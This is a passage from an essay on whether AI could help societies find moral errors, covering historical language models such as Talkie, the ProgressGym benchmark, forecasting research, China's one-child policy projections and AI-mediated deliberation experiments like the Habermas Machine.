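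The researchers drew questions from two pools. One had about 420 questions, most of them first asked in Gallup polls between 1935 and 1969. The other came from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their opinions since 1972. From the General Social Survey, the researchers kept only the question in each subject on which opinion had moved most, which left 44. They then removed questions from both pools that depended on facts, that a reader in 1930 would not have understood, or that Talkie could not answer with a verdict.

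The study used 12 of the 41 remaining questions, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. They covered married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, smacking children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high office, police permits for guns, and whether an openly gay person should be allowed to teach.

Yakura and colleagues say that these are contested questions, not a neutral sample of morality. Two models could agree on 990 of 1,000 moral questions and still disagree on ten of twelve if the twelve came from subjects on which opinion had changed. Talkie and GPT-5.5 would presumably both condemn murder and theft. The result does show that the two models differ on many of the questions where people have changed their minds, which are the ones that matter for finding moral errors.

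The way the researchers collected answers also sharpened the contrast. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so they made it choose one. They asked each model each question 25 times and generally used an answer from the more common side. Talkie was divided on euthanasia and on smacking children. On interracial marriage, they used an answer calling it "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The published answer would have been the same even if three of Talkie's 25 answers had defended such marriages, and those three would matter to someone looking for moral errors.

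It is also uncertain how well Talkie represents opinion in 1930. Its answers matched the majority in the old polls on five of the eight Gallup questions, but those polls all came after its training text ends. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers used the version of Talkie that Claude models had helped to train. GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in much more than the date of its text, so a fairer comparison would use the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues built, which has the same design but was trained on the modern web.

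The twelve questions were part of an experiment in which 240 people each tried to predict the answers of one of the two models and chatted with it. Beforehand, both groups thought that people a hundred years ago cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. Those who talked to Talkie lowered their rating of people a hundred years ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. The other group's rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

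Talking to Talkie did not make people noticeably more likely to reconsider their own values. But one participant wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking". A model that shares the errors of 1930 might help some people look for today's errors, though the researchers measured effects only minutes after the conversation.

### People missing from the archive

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), objects to treating these models as voices from the past. It argues that they model the texts that happen to survive, which depend on who could write, what kinds of writing people published and what libraries kept. It separates claims about texts, about public discussion and about whole populations. For example, a model might support the claim that most surviving books from the 1740s accept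 slavery, but it would take much more evidence to show that most people at the time accepted it.

Talkie is biased toward the sorts of people who wrote for print in the nineteenth century. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the characters it produces are often physicians, journalists and gentlemen, and that a surprising number are in London.

If a model trained on the texts of 1750 failed to condemn slavery, it might be because it had almost no testimony from slaves, who knew most about the harm. Its failure would be weak evidence about whether people at the time could have recognised the error. Modern models have a milder form of the same problem, since they learn little from people who rarely write and nothing directly from animals.

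The objection is weaker against using a model to find errors. A model doesn't have to represent the people of 1750 to detect that their slave trade conflicted with their Bible.

### Following and predicting moral change

Qiu and colleagues wanted to train AI systems to keep up with moral change and perhaps anticipate it. They collected texts dating from 1221 to 2022 and made two models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to stand in for the people of that time. They used more than 5,000 questions to measure the models' values on 19 scales, covering matters such as honesty, loyalty and beliefs about the universe. In their method, an AI system learns from the preferences of each century's stand-ins in chronological order.

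| Task | What the system has to do | Best score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | Match the values of each century as it arrives | 7.0 | 8 |
| PG-Predict | Match the values of later centuries in advance | 31.7 | 45 |
| PG-Coevolve | Influence the stand-ins so that their values come closer to those of later centuries | 39.0 | 45 |

The simpler of the two approaches tested retrains the system on the preferences of the current century. The other extends past trends into the future. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a century scores +1 if its people prefer the first and −1 if they prefer the second. If one century scores −1 and the next scores +1, a straight line through the two scores gives 2 × 1 − (−1) = +3 for the century after that, a strong preference for the first answer. A more elaborate version fits a curve to three centuries and predicts two centuries ahead.

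The simpler approach made no predictions but scored highest for prediction, at 31.7. Extending the trend scored 31.3 with a straight line and 30.1 with a curve. With a different training method, the curve scored highest, at 29.5. These results, which Qiu and colleagues call exploratory, don't show that extending a trend is better than keeping up with changes as they happen.

Even the high scores may mean little. The stand-ins for different centuries had very similar values on some basic moral questions, so a system that hardly changed could still score well. Qiu and colleagues also admit that the stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. They made each one by further training Llama 3, a modern model, so the eighteenth-century stand-in had already learned from modern writing that slavery was wrong. That makes it useless for the question about 1750.

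Later models such as Talkie avoid most of this problem because they are trained on old text from the start. Yakura and colleagues suggest building a series of such models with cutoff dates ranging from 1900 to 2000. The series could provide better stand-ins, but it would cover one century instead of nine.

The main problem is that a trend can lead in the wrong direction, and better stand-ins would not solve it. ProgressGym's scoring counts any move towards the values of later centuries as progress, and Qiu and colleagues deliberately made no assumption about which values are better. In the first half of the eighteenth century, slave ships took about 2.6 million people from Africa, more than in all the years before 1701. Anyone who extended that trend from 1750 would have predicted more slavery, and the prediction would have been accurate for the next fifty years.

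Extrapolating from trends also can't supply ideas that nobody has had yet. Qiu and colleagues think that new concepts have been a major force in moral progress and that extrapolation is poorly suited to finding them. If Nagel is right that the case for free expression needed a new idea of the individual, no trend in medieval opinion would have led to that idea. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI systems might instead help by doing moral philosophy.

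### Tests of moral reasoning

Many tests of models' morals check only the final answer, so a model can pass by repeating what people usually say. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, tested models' reasoning to see whether they could serve as the moral assistants that philosophers have proposed. In one case, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The first task is to turn a general value, such as the sanctity of life, into a rule for this situation, and the second is to decide whether a particular action breaks that rule. The models judged reasoning that the researchers gave them and also wrote their own.

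The best model, a version of Qwen 2.5, scored 62 out of 100. The models found it much easier to apply a rule than to derive one. When the top model wrote its own reasoning, a grading program accepted about 97 per cent of its work on applying rules and 70 per cent on deriving them. These figures are rough, because the grading program agreed with human judges only about three-quarters of the time. The test covered only open models and excluded those that reason at length before answering, so it can't show what the best models of 2026 can do.

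In a newer test of the same kind, judges could still penalize a model for finding a moral error. Galatolo and colleagues relied on eight people with graduate-level education to decide which reasoning was good. Eight educated Londoners in 1750 might well have marked down a model for concluding that nobody should own slaves. The same doubt applies to studies cited by Galatolo and colleagues in which people rated models' moral answers as more thoughtful or trustworthy than human ones. High ratings show that people like the answers, but an answer that exposed a widely accepted wrong might be unpopular at first.

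### From accepted principles to a rejected conclusion

Abolitionists often argued from principles that their opponents shared. The Germantown Quakers reasoned in only a few steps from the Golden Rule to the conclusion that slavery was wrong, and a model that can apply a rule to a case should be able to follow those steps.

But a model may contain a principle without applying it. Some people who talked to Talkie noticed that it produced statements supporting equality in general but judgements that treated particular groups as unequal. It took someone from 2026 to connect the two and see the contradiction.

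Pointing out the contradiction might not have been enough in 1750, because the slaveholders Anderson describes also accepted the Golden Rule. A model that had learned from its texts that slaves were unfit for freedom could apply the rule correctly and still conclude, as the slaveholders did, that slavery was justified. To condemn slavery, it would also have to doubt this widely repeated claim, perhaps because travellers' accounts of Africa contradicted it.

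There is a little evidence that historical models can go beyond their texts. Levine and colleagues showed Talkie some example Python programs and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded only with very simple programs. In one case, it was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Talkie had learned from text that predates digital computers, so it could not have copied the answer. The step from the Golden Rule to abolition is arguably no longer than this one, though people had reasons to resist abolition that don't apply to a change in a program.

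Modern chatbots can easily write the case against slavery, but they have learned from thousands of people who made it before. Their arguments against factory farming also follow ones that philosophers have published for decades. A convincing test would need a model whose training data did not include the conclusion.

Researchers could train a model from scratch on texts from before 1750, removing every argument against slavery but keeping the Bible, the law books and the accounts of the slave trade. They would then ask it about a long list of practices without hinting at which were wrong. The model would pass if it condemned slavery in most of its answers, including when the questioner wrote as a merchant, and if it gave reasons that its training texts supported. A single condemnation among 25 defences would show only that the model could produce the argument.

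The list would also have to include sound norms and bad reforms, to count false alarms. A model that condemned marriage, private property and the punishment of murderers along with slavery would not help to identify moral errors. For a model of 1930, one of the bad reforms could be compulsory sterilisation, which many educated reformers of the 1920s wanted for people they considered unfit to have children. A model that always endorsed reforms would have endorsed this one.

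Historians would have to list the period's moral errors before anyone saw the model's answers, and they would still be judging the model by the values of their own time. Even so, a model that condemned slavery from the texts of 1750 and accepted most sound norms would have done what very few people did then. That would be a good reason to run the same method on today's texts and take its answers seriously.

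## Predicting the long-run consequences of norms

Even a model that identified slavery as wrong from the texts of 1750 might have failed to predict what would happen after abolition. Most British abolitionists in 1807 were right about the slave trade but wrong to expect slavery to decline without it. Better forecasts would help reformers. They might also answer the traditionalists' worry that a new norm's harm can take decades to show, because if AI could predict that harm, people would not have to live through it first.

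### What a forecast would have to include

In a country where people expect adult children to take in their elderly parents, the government might ask an AI system what would happen if this norm died out.

The system would need a causal model of the norm's own effects. Comparing countries with and without the norm would not be enough, because countries where old people live alone also tend to be richer and have smaller families. The system would have to work out who now gives up paid work to look after a parent, whether anyone would build enough care homes, and how often children would still see their grandparents.

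The forecast would also need a time horizon. Within five years, some daughters might go back to work, but after forty years, people who grew up without a grandparent in the house would be deciding how much to do for their own parents. A forecast that stopped at five years might show only gains.

The forecast would also have to compare the change with what would have happened anyway. Suppose the share of families that take in a parent falls from 80 to 50 per cent after a campaign against the norm. If it would have fallen to 60 per cent without the campaign, because families were getting smaller, the campaign caused only 10 points of the 30-point fall. But the 60 per cent figure has to be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign.

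The hardest effects to count are changes in what people value. Suppose 80 in 100 old people today would hate to live apart from their children, but only 30 in 100 would mind once everyone was used to it. A shift to living apart would harm 80 in 100 judged by today's wishes, but 30 in 100 judged by later ones. More data can't settle which figure to use, so reporting only one of them involves an unstated moral choice.

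### Why distant effects are hard to foresee

In a 1936 article, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists Merton's causes as ignorance, complexity, error, pressing interests, basic values, and predictions made public.

AI should help most with ignorance and error. It may do little when people badly want an immediate result, because they tend to ignore later effects even when they know about them. Basic values cause a different problem, because following a norm can gradually weaken support for it. Merton's example was the Protestants who worked hard and spent little out of religious duty. They grew rich, and wealth made the duty harder to keep up.

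A public prediction can change the outcome it predicts, an effect social scientists call reflexivity. Karl Marx predicted that workers would get steadily poorer. Merton pointed out that this prediction encouraged workers to form unions, which then helped to prevent that outcome. Forecasts about norms are especially likely to have such effects. If Bicchieri is right that people follow many norms because they expect others to, a trusted forecast that most people will soon abandon such a norm gives them a reason to abandon it now. The forecast would come true, but that would not show that the forecaster had understood the norm. An AI system that advised hundreds of millions of people could make its own forecasts come true in this way without intending to.

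Philosophers call a more general form of this worry cluelessness. James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* sets out his argument that any action that affects who is born has enormous effects that nobody can trace, and that a great many actions do this, including some that seem trivial. On this argument, the consequences people can foresee are a tiny part of the total. A change in the norms of marriage or work alters who meets whom and when they have children, so Lenman's argument applies to nearly every reform.

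Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, thinks that cases like the bandit's are less troubling than they look. The bandit has no reason to think that sparing the woman is more likely than killing her to lead to a tyrant. Suppose sparing her does 100 units of foreseeable good, and its unforeseeable effects are equally likely to be a million units better or worse than those of killing her. On average these cancel out, so he should still spare her. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

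In complex cluelessness, people have reasons to expect lasting effects in both directions but no good way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that saves children's lives and so may change the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and it seems wrong to assume that they balance. Most norms probably present the same problem. Easier divorce, for example, lets people leave cruel marriages but may also change how much couples invest in a marriage.

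In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), Yim argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she thinks. Burch-Brown, by contrast, thinks in *Clues for Consequentialists* that Lenman was too pessimistic, because statistics can show that some patterns of action tend to have better results even if nobody can trace the results of a single action. A doctor can't know what each patient will go on to do, but can still have good reason to think that curing people usually helps. This reply works best when people have taken the same kind of action many times, but a society usually changes a given norm only once.

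### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Few people have tested forecasts that look decades ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often difficult to score, partly because they concern circumstances or measures that did not exist when people made them. Some did well, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980, which made the total easier to predict.

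The best test comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that he could not fully score until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether certain borders would change.

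The table gives average Brier scores. A Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not). Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
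| Nuclear weapons: always give the average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always give the average rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear experts predicted well even 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72 per cent chance to events that happened and a 9 per cent chance to those that did not. When they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-experts. They also beat the average rates, which was hard because those rates were calculated in hindsight. They spent about a minute on each country.

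Experts on borders had no such advantage, and everyone's accuracy on borders fell more than twice as fast with time. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions they thought forecasters had a reasonable chance of getting right, and they say the period was calm. If a nuclear war had broken out, the nuclear experts would have scored worse than the non-experts, because the experts thought war less likely. We can observe only one history, so we can't tell whether the experts were right about the risk or lucky.

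No one in the study forecast the effects of a norm. People can check whether a country tested a bomb, but they may still disagree in 2050 about whether a change in family life did harm. The forecasters also only had to predict what would happen, whereas a government considering a reform needs to know what would happen with and without it.

More data does not always help either. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams used these to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

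Many teams used machine learning, but the best entries did only slightly better than a simple model that used four facts about each family. They accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. The choice of method made little difference, and the families that one team found hard to predict were mostly hard for the others too, which suggests that the data lacked the necessary information.

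This result does not rule out good forecasts about norms, because averages are often easier to predict than individual lives. An insurer can predict roughly how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones. However, insurers can count on next year's drivers being much like last year's, whereas a new norm may change how people behave.

### How AI forecasters compare

Language models have become good at predicting what people will say in experiments. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4, then a leading model, the materials from 70 survey experiments on Americans and had it predict how different groups would answer. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. It did at least as well on experiments that were still unpublished when its training ended, so the results could not have been in its training data. It was less accurate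 on field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey.

Models have also been catching up with people at predicting events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) were still ahead of the best model on its ongoing ForecastBench test. It projected that models would match them around the end of 2026. The best AI systems are therefore probably close to the best people on questions that resolve within months, and may already have passed them.

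This success carries over only partly to effects that take decades. In most of those survey experiments, people read a message and answered questions a few minutes later. A model might predict very well how Americans would react to an argument for a four-day week but be unable to predict how a four-day week would affect friendships by 2050. Its training data includes many reactions to arguments, but it can't include effects that haven't happened yet.

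Slow feedback is another obstacle. A system that forecasts next month's events can learn from hundreds of results a year, but one that makes 25-year forecasts in 2026 gets its first results in 2051. Historical language models might shorten the wait. Researchers could ask a model trained on texts from before 1931 what would follow if more married women took paid work, and compare its answer with what happened over the next fifty years. They would have to make sure that the training data contained no later text, since some got into Talkie's. They would also have to decide how much of what happened was due to more married women taking paid work.

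AI should be better than most people at calculating how small yearly risks accumulate. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance of it happening at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who had estimated a risk over five years usually raised their estimate too little when they then considered 25 years. They also found that averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years, because individual errors partly cancelled out. An AI system can produce a thousand forecasts in an hour, but copies of one model share many errors, which averaging does not remove.

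### China's one-child policy

In 1980 the Chinese government began trying to limit most couples to one child, and its scientific case rested on computer projections spanning a hundred years. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy*, the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2003) argues that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, although Americans usually saw it as the product of a repressive communist government.

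A group led by Song Jian, a missile scientist who had trained in Moscow in cybernetics, the study of how to control systems, made the projections. China had few demographers left to challenge him. According to UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), Mao's government had all but destroyed sociology and demography, while most defence scientists could keep working. Wenxuecity (2024), a Chinese-language news site, reports that Song met the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder in the Netherlands in 1975 and again in Finland in 1978. Olsder told him how mathematicians, prompted by warnings that the world's resources were limited, had applied their models to birth rates. By the end of 1979 Song was sending reports to Chinese officials.

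Song's group calculated a birth rate for China in the same way that engineers calculate how to steer a missile. They chose a target of no more than 700 million Chinese in about 2080, described how births and deaths change a population, and worked out the birth rate that would reach the target. That rate was closer to one child per woman than two. Song calculated that China would have 4.26 billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each.

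A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A population stays level in the long run if women have about 2.1 children each. If they have three, each generation is about 3/2.1, or 1.43, times as large as the last, and after four generations China's population of about a billion would grow to about 4.2 billion. If they have 2.7, it would grow to only about 2.7 billion, so the projection depended heavily on the assumption that the number of children per woman would stay fixed for a century.

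That number had just fallen by half, from nearly six children per woman in about 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015, *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*). Much of the fall was due to an earlier campaign of compulsory birth limits, so Song could reasonably have feared a rebound. But he had no good reason to assume that Chinese women would have three children each for the next hundred years.

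Marketplace (2010) summarises Greenhalgh's other criticisms. China had no reliable population data at the time, and the formulas did not account for how the limit would affect the people living under it. Liang Zhongtang, a critic of the plan, told officials at key meetings that many rural families would find it unthinkable to have only one child. Officials could also have chosen a voluntary policy or a two-child limit. But Song had computers, the trust of top leaders and projections that "wowed" his audience. In *Just One Child*, her book on the policy, Greenhalgh argues that the government's political survival after Mao depended on embracing science, which made a scientific-looking answer hard to refuse.

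Chinese leaders foresaw some of the later problems of the one-child policy. They discussed the risk that the country would run short of workers, soldiers and people to look after the old, but they ranked economic growth higher. This is an example of Merton's pressing interest, and they would have learned little from a more accurate forecast. To reassure people, officials said that China could change the policy if births fell too far, and the Party mentioned a period of 30 years in an open letter in 1980.

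Enforcement of the one-child policy peaked in 1983. Whyte and colleagues report that China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations that year. Even so, the birth rate fluctuated for most of the 1980s and began a lasting fall only near the end of the decade. From 1984 the government let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. China now has a rapidly ageing population and far more young men than young women.

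The government allowed all couples two children from 2016 and has since tried to persuade them to have more, with little success. Officials had assumed that they could reverse the effects of the one-child policy. China Leadership Monitor argues that the policy changed what families wanted, so that parents now put a great deal into very few children, and that the country is unlikely to escape this "low fertility trap". Song's model could not have predicted this, because it treated the birth rate as something the government would set and left out parents' wishes.

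### How much the projections mattered

Several writers think Greenhalgh's history overstates the role of Song's projections or gets their origins wrong. White, in *China’s Population Policy in Historical Context*, stresses that the Chinese state had claimed a role in regulating births since the 1950s and had enforced limits since the early 1970s. Only the one-child limit and the leaders' stronger commitment to enforcing it were new. Whyte and colleagues draw on Greenhalgh's work and call Song's claims pseudo-scientific, but they note that leaders were already considering a one-child rule in 1978, before his reports reached them. On this account, the projections gave leaders a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do.

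A blog post, *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, disputes the link to the Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. It says that Song's name does not appear in the proceedings of the 1978 Helsinki congress. It also says that the only Western work Greenhalgh can show he cited is *Blueprint for Survival*, which did not use computer models of the world. But Wenxuecity reports that Song and Olsder met at a conference in Finland that year, and Olsder recalls discussing warnings of limited resources and applying mathematical models to birth rates. Olsder also thinks China would have adopted some kind of population policy without these meetings, though perhaps later.

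Greenhalgh claims less than some of these critics suggest. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she says that Song's science broke a political deadlock and persuaded leaders that his solution was the only way out. This could be true even if the leaders already wanted a stricter policy. The projections probably mattered most in the choice of a one-child limit over a two-child limit.

Even with hindsight, researchers can't agree on what China's one-child policy did. Chinese officials have said that it prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced this number to a study that extended the 1950 to 1970 trend in birth rates in a straight line, which gave 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. In 16 countries that had similar birth rates to China's in 1970 but no compulsory limits, the average in 1998 was 22.0. China was also growing richer much faster than most of them,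 which would have lowered its birth rate further.

The demographer Daniel Goodkind later defended a figure of about 400 million. According to Science's *Analysis of China’s one-child policy sparks uproar* (2017), Goodkind assumed that without the policy, births per woman would have jumped from 2.8 in 1979 to 4.0 in 1980, because China had lowered the marriage age and parents would have made up for lost time. Wang, Cai and their colleagues called this assumption the "secret ingredient" of the result. Such a jump in one year seems unlikely, but no one can check it. If demographers with 35 years of records can't settle what would have happened without the policy, an AI system working in 1979 couldn't have either.

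Such a system could still have improved the debate. It could have shown officials how much the result changed if women had 2.7 children instead of three, and it could have found other countries where births were falling without compulsion. Liang could have used it to quantify his objection. But the target of 700 million also depended on a judgement about how people ought to live, and a better model would still have calculated how to reach that target if Song had entered it. Officials who wanted a stricter limit could also have asked AI to make the best case for one, and they would have got a more persuasive report than Song's.

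### Errors that need no long forecast

The best reply to doubts about forecasting is that many of the gravest moral errors can be recognised from the harm they are already doing. In 1983, Chinese officials were pressing women into abortions and sterilisations they did not want, and nobody needed to know China's population in 2080 to see that this was wrong. Slavery separated families and killed people from the start, and its victims could have said so at any time during the four centuries of the Atlantic trade. A detector that looked only for severe harm to people living at the time would have found slavery, though it would miss slow harms.

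The reply also answers much of the worry about cluelessness. If the distant effects of ending slavery were as likely to be good as bad, the immediate harm of slavery was enough to decide the matter. Anyone with particular reasons to fear the distant effects had to state them so that others could examine them. Condorcet, for example, stated his fears about immediate emancipation.

People who want to keep a norm are forecasting too, since they expect the future to be better with it than without it. Traditionalists can fairly say that they have more evidence, because an old norm has a long record and may contain knowledge that nobody has put into words. But that record is a good guide only while conditions stay roughly the same. The expectation that children will take in their elderly parents developed when families had several children to share the work and fewer people lived to 90. Two only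 children who marry in China today may have four parents to look after, and they can't predict how that will go from centuries of experience with larger families.

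## Whether AI gives dissenters a hearing

Even if AI can't predict the effects of changing a norm, it might draw attention to people who already know the effects of the current one. The first people to condemn a moral error have usually had little power, and others have ignored or punished them. The Quakers' yearly meeting declined to take a stand on the Germantown petition, and the authorities in Jamaica executed hundreds of people after the revolt of 1831. A society that wants to find its errors early therefore has to look for them among views that most of its members reject.

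Most of those views are probably wrong, so a useful tool would have to get dissenters a hearing and help listeners judge what they hear.

### How AI might help

Dissenters often put their case in terms that their opponents won't listen to, and AI could help them rephrase it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model suggested rewordings to people discussing politics with opponents. The suggestions improved mutual understanding but did not change anyone's views on policy. Enríquez and colleagues count this as a success because the AI did not steer people, but it is a limited success for a dissenter who wants to change opponents' minds.

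AI could also connect people who don't know they share a complaint. If a factory process injures one worker in each of 200 towns, each may blame bad luck, but a system that read all 200 complaints could detect the pattern. Online platforms such as Pol.is already group thousands of comments by how people vote on them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives an example of how slow the usual process can be. In the early 2000s, Americans began to object that the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair to some patients. Public consultation led to a better formula, which weighs ten factors, but it took 20 years. Reading people's comments surely caused only part of the delay.

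The hardest case is a victim who can't complain at all. In Forethought's essay on moral convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that oppressed groups won much past progress for themselves, by persuading, protesting and striking. Chickens can't do any of this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might be worse off, because their designers could make them enjoy servitude that was still wrong, and they would then never complain.

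AI could argue for such victims from evidence about their behaviour and how people treat them. Chickens cannot ask for an advocate, so people would have to give the AI that task and decide what it should count as a chicken's interests. An advocate for digital minds might itself be a digital mind, trained by a company that profits from such minds' work, so if it did not object, that would be little evidence that they are treated well.

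### The Habermas Machine

The best-known test of AI as a mediator used the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

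Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these rankings to run a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. Members voted for a winner and then wrote criticisms of it, which the system used to draft new versions.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were members of the public whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform a professional mediator. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points in the main experiments, but it did not rise in a separate experiment where people only read each other's opinions.

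Tessler and colleagues also measured how much the statements reflected minority views. On a scale from 0 (the majority's position) to 100 (the minority's), the first statements averaged 29, which matched the minority's average share of the group. The statements revised after criticism averaged 36. Dissenters therefore influenced the text more than their numbers alone would predict. But members' own opinions more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

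A statement at 36 is still a compromise, and compromise is a poor way to correct a grave moral error. Suppose that in a group of five Britons in 1792, four had supported the slave trade and one had wanted to abolish it at once. A machine built to find common ground might have proposed less crowded ships or gradual abolition, and the four could have felt they had dealt with the objection. The captives would have had no say, because the machine mediates only among the people who take part. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts and that harmful opinions can produce a harmful statement.

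Whoever runs the system can change how it counts the predicted votes, and an earlier version included a setting that considered only the most dissatisfied member. This would protect a lone abolitionist, but also a lone slaveholder among four abolitionists. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also warns that the system may misjudge what people want if they write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and these would include many of the people with the most to complain about.

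Later trials have tended to confirm that AI can bring people closer together. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), groups whose members had first thought the issue through with an AI converged more in discussion than other groups. Opinions moved in the same direction with and without the AI, so there was no sign that it had steered people. Enríquez and colleagues report that AI questioning can also make extreme positions more moderate. But immediate abolition was once an extreme position. A tool that makes everyone more moderate would have helped the slaves by calming some slaveholders, but it would also have calmed some abolitionists.

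### Speaking up to the boss

Members of those groups had equal power, but dissenters usually have less power than the people they disagree with. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 96 people in South Korea made business decisions, such as whom to promote, in groups of four. In each group, three people played senior staff and one played a junior whose instructions favoured a different choice.

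Some groups had no AI. In others, an AI questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. In a third set of groups, the AI also took private messages from the junior, reworded them and posted them as its own. The researchers expected the junior to feel safest in these groups because the seniors could not tell which objections came from the junior.

| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI argues against the majority | AI also relays the junior's messages |
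|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with how the group decided | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The opposite happened. Seniors paid little attention to arguments they thought came from a machine, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors then watched the group dismiss their arguments and couldn't defend them without revealing whose they were. The AI that gave only its own arguments did better, because it made disagreement seem normal and left the juniors feeling less alone. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reported an earlier experiment with 48 people, in which such an AI also made participants more satisfied, especially the juniors.

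Whichever version they used, the groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80 per cent of the time. The juniors who were happier with the process had a better atmosphere but hardly any more power. Only 24 people played juniors, and they were defending opinions that the researchers had given them. Real dissenters might be more persistent, though they would also have more to lose. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, add that the organisations that most need such tools may be the least likely to adopt them.

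The result fits Anderson's view that powerful people respond when someone stops a norm from working as usual. The seniors could ignore the AI without consequence. They might have found it harder to ignore a colleague who was willing to be named, and harder still to ignore ten such colleagues. An AI that helped juniors in different departments find each other might therefore achieve more than one that spoke for them anonymously.

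### Whose views the summary leaves out

A government that receives 10,000 comments will probably ask an AI to summarise them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions. A separate program, trained on people's ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions per question and asked the writers whether most Americans would disagree with their view. The summaries represented those who said yes less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. A gap of 0.08 is about the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers used a random group of the same size instead. The program that judged the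 summaries matched people's judgments only moderately well, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as one that welcomed tariffs because they restarted conversations about race. Most models represented these less well too. Fewer than one in ten of the people in the two groups combined belonged to both. Some people felt alone in holding a fairly common view and would gain from learning how many others agree with them. People who had a rare idea without knowing it matter more for detecting errors, because the first argument against an accepted practice is likely to look like a stray remark.

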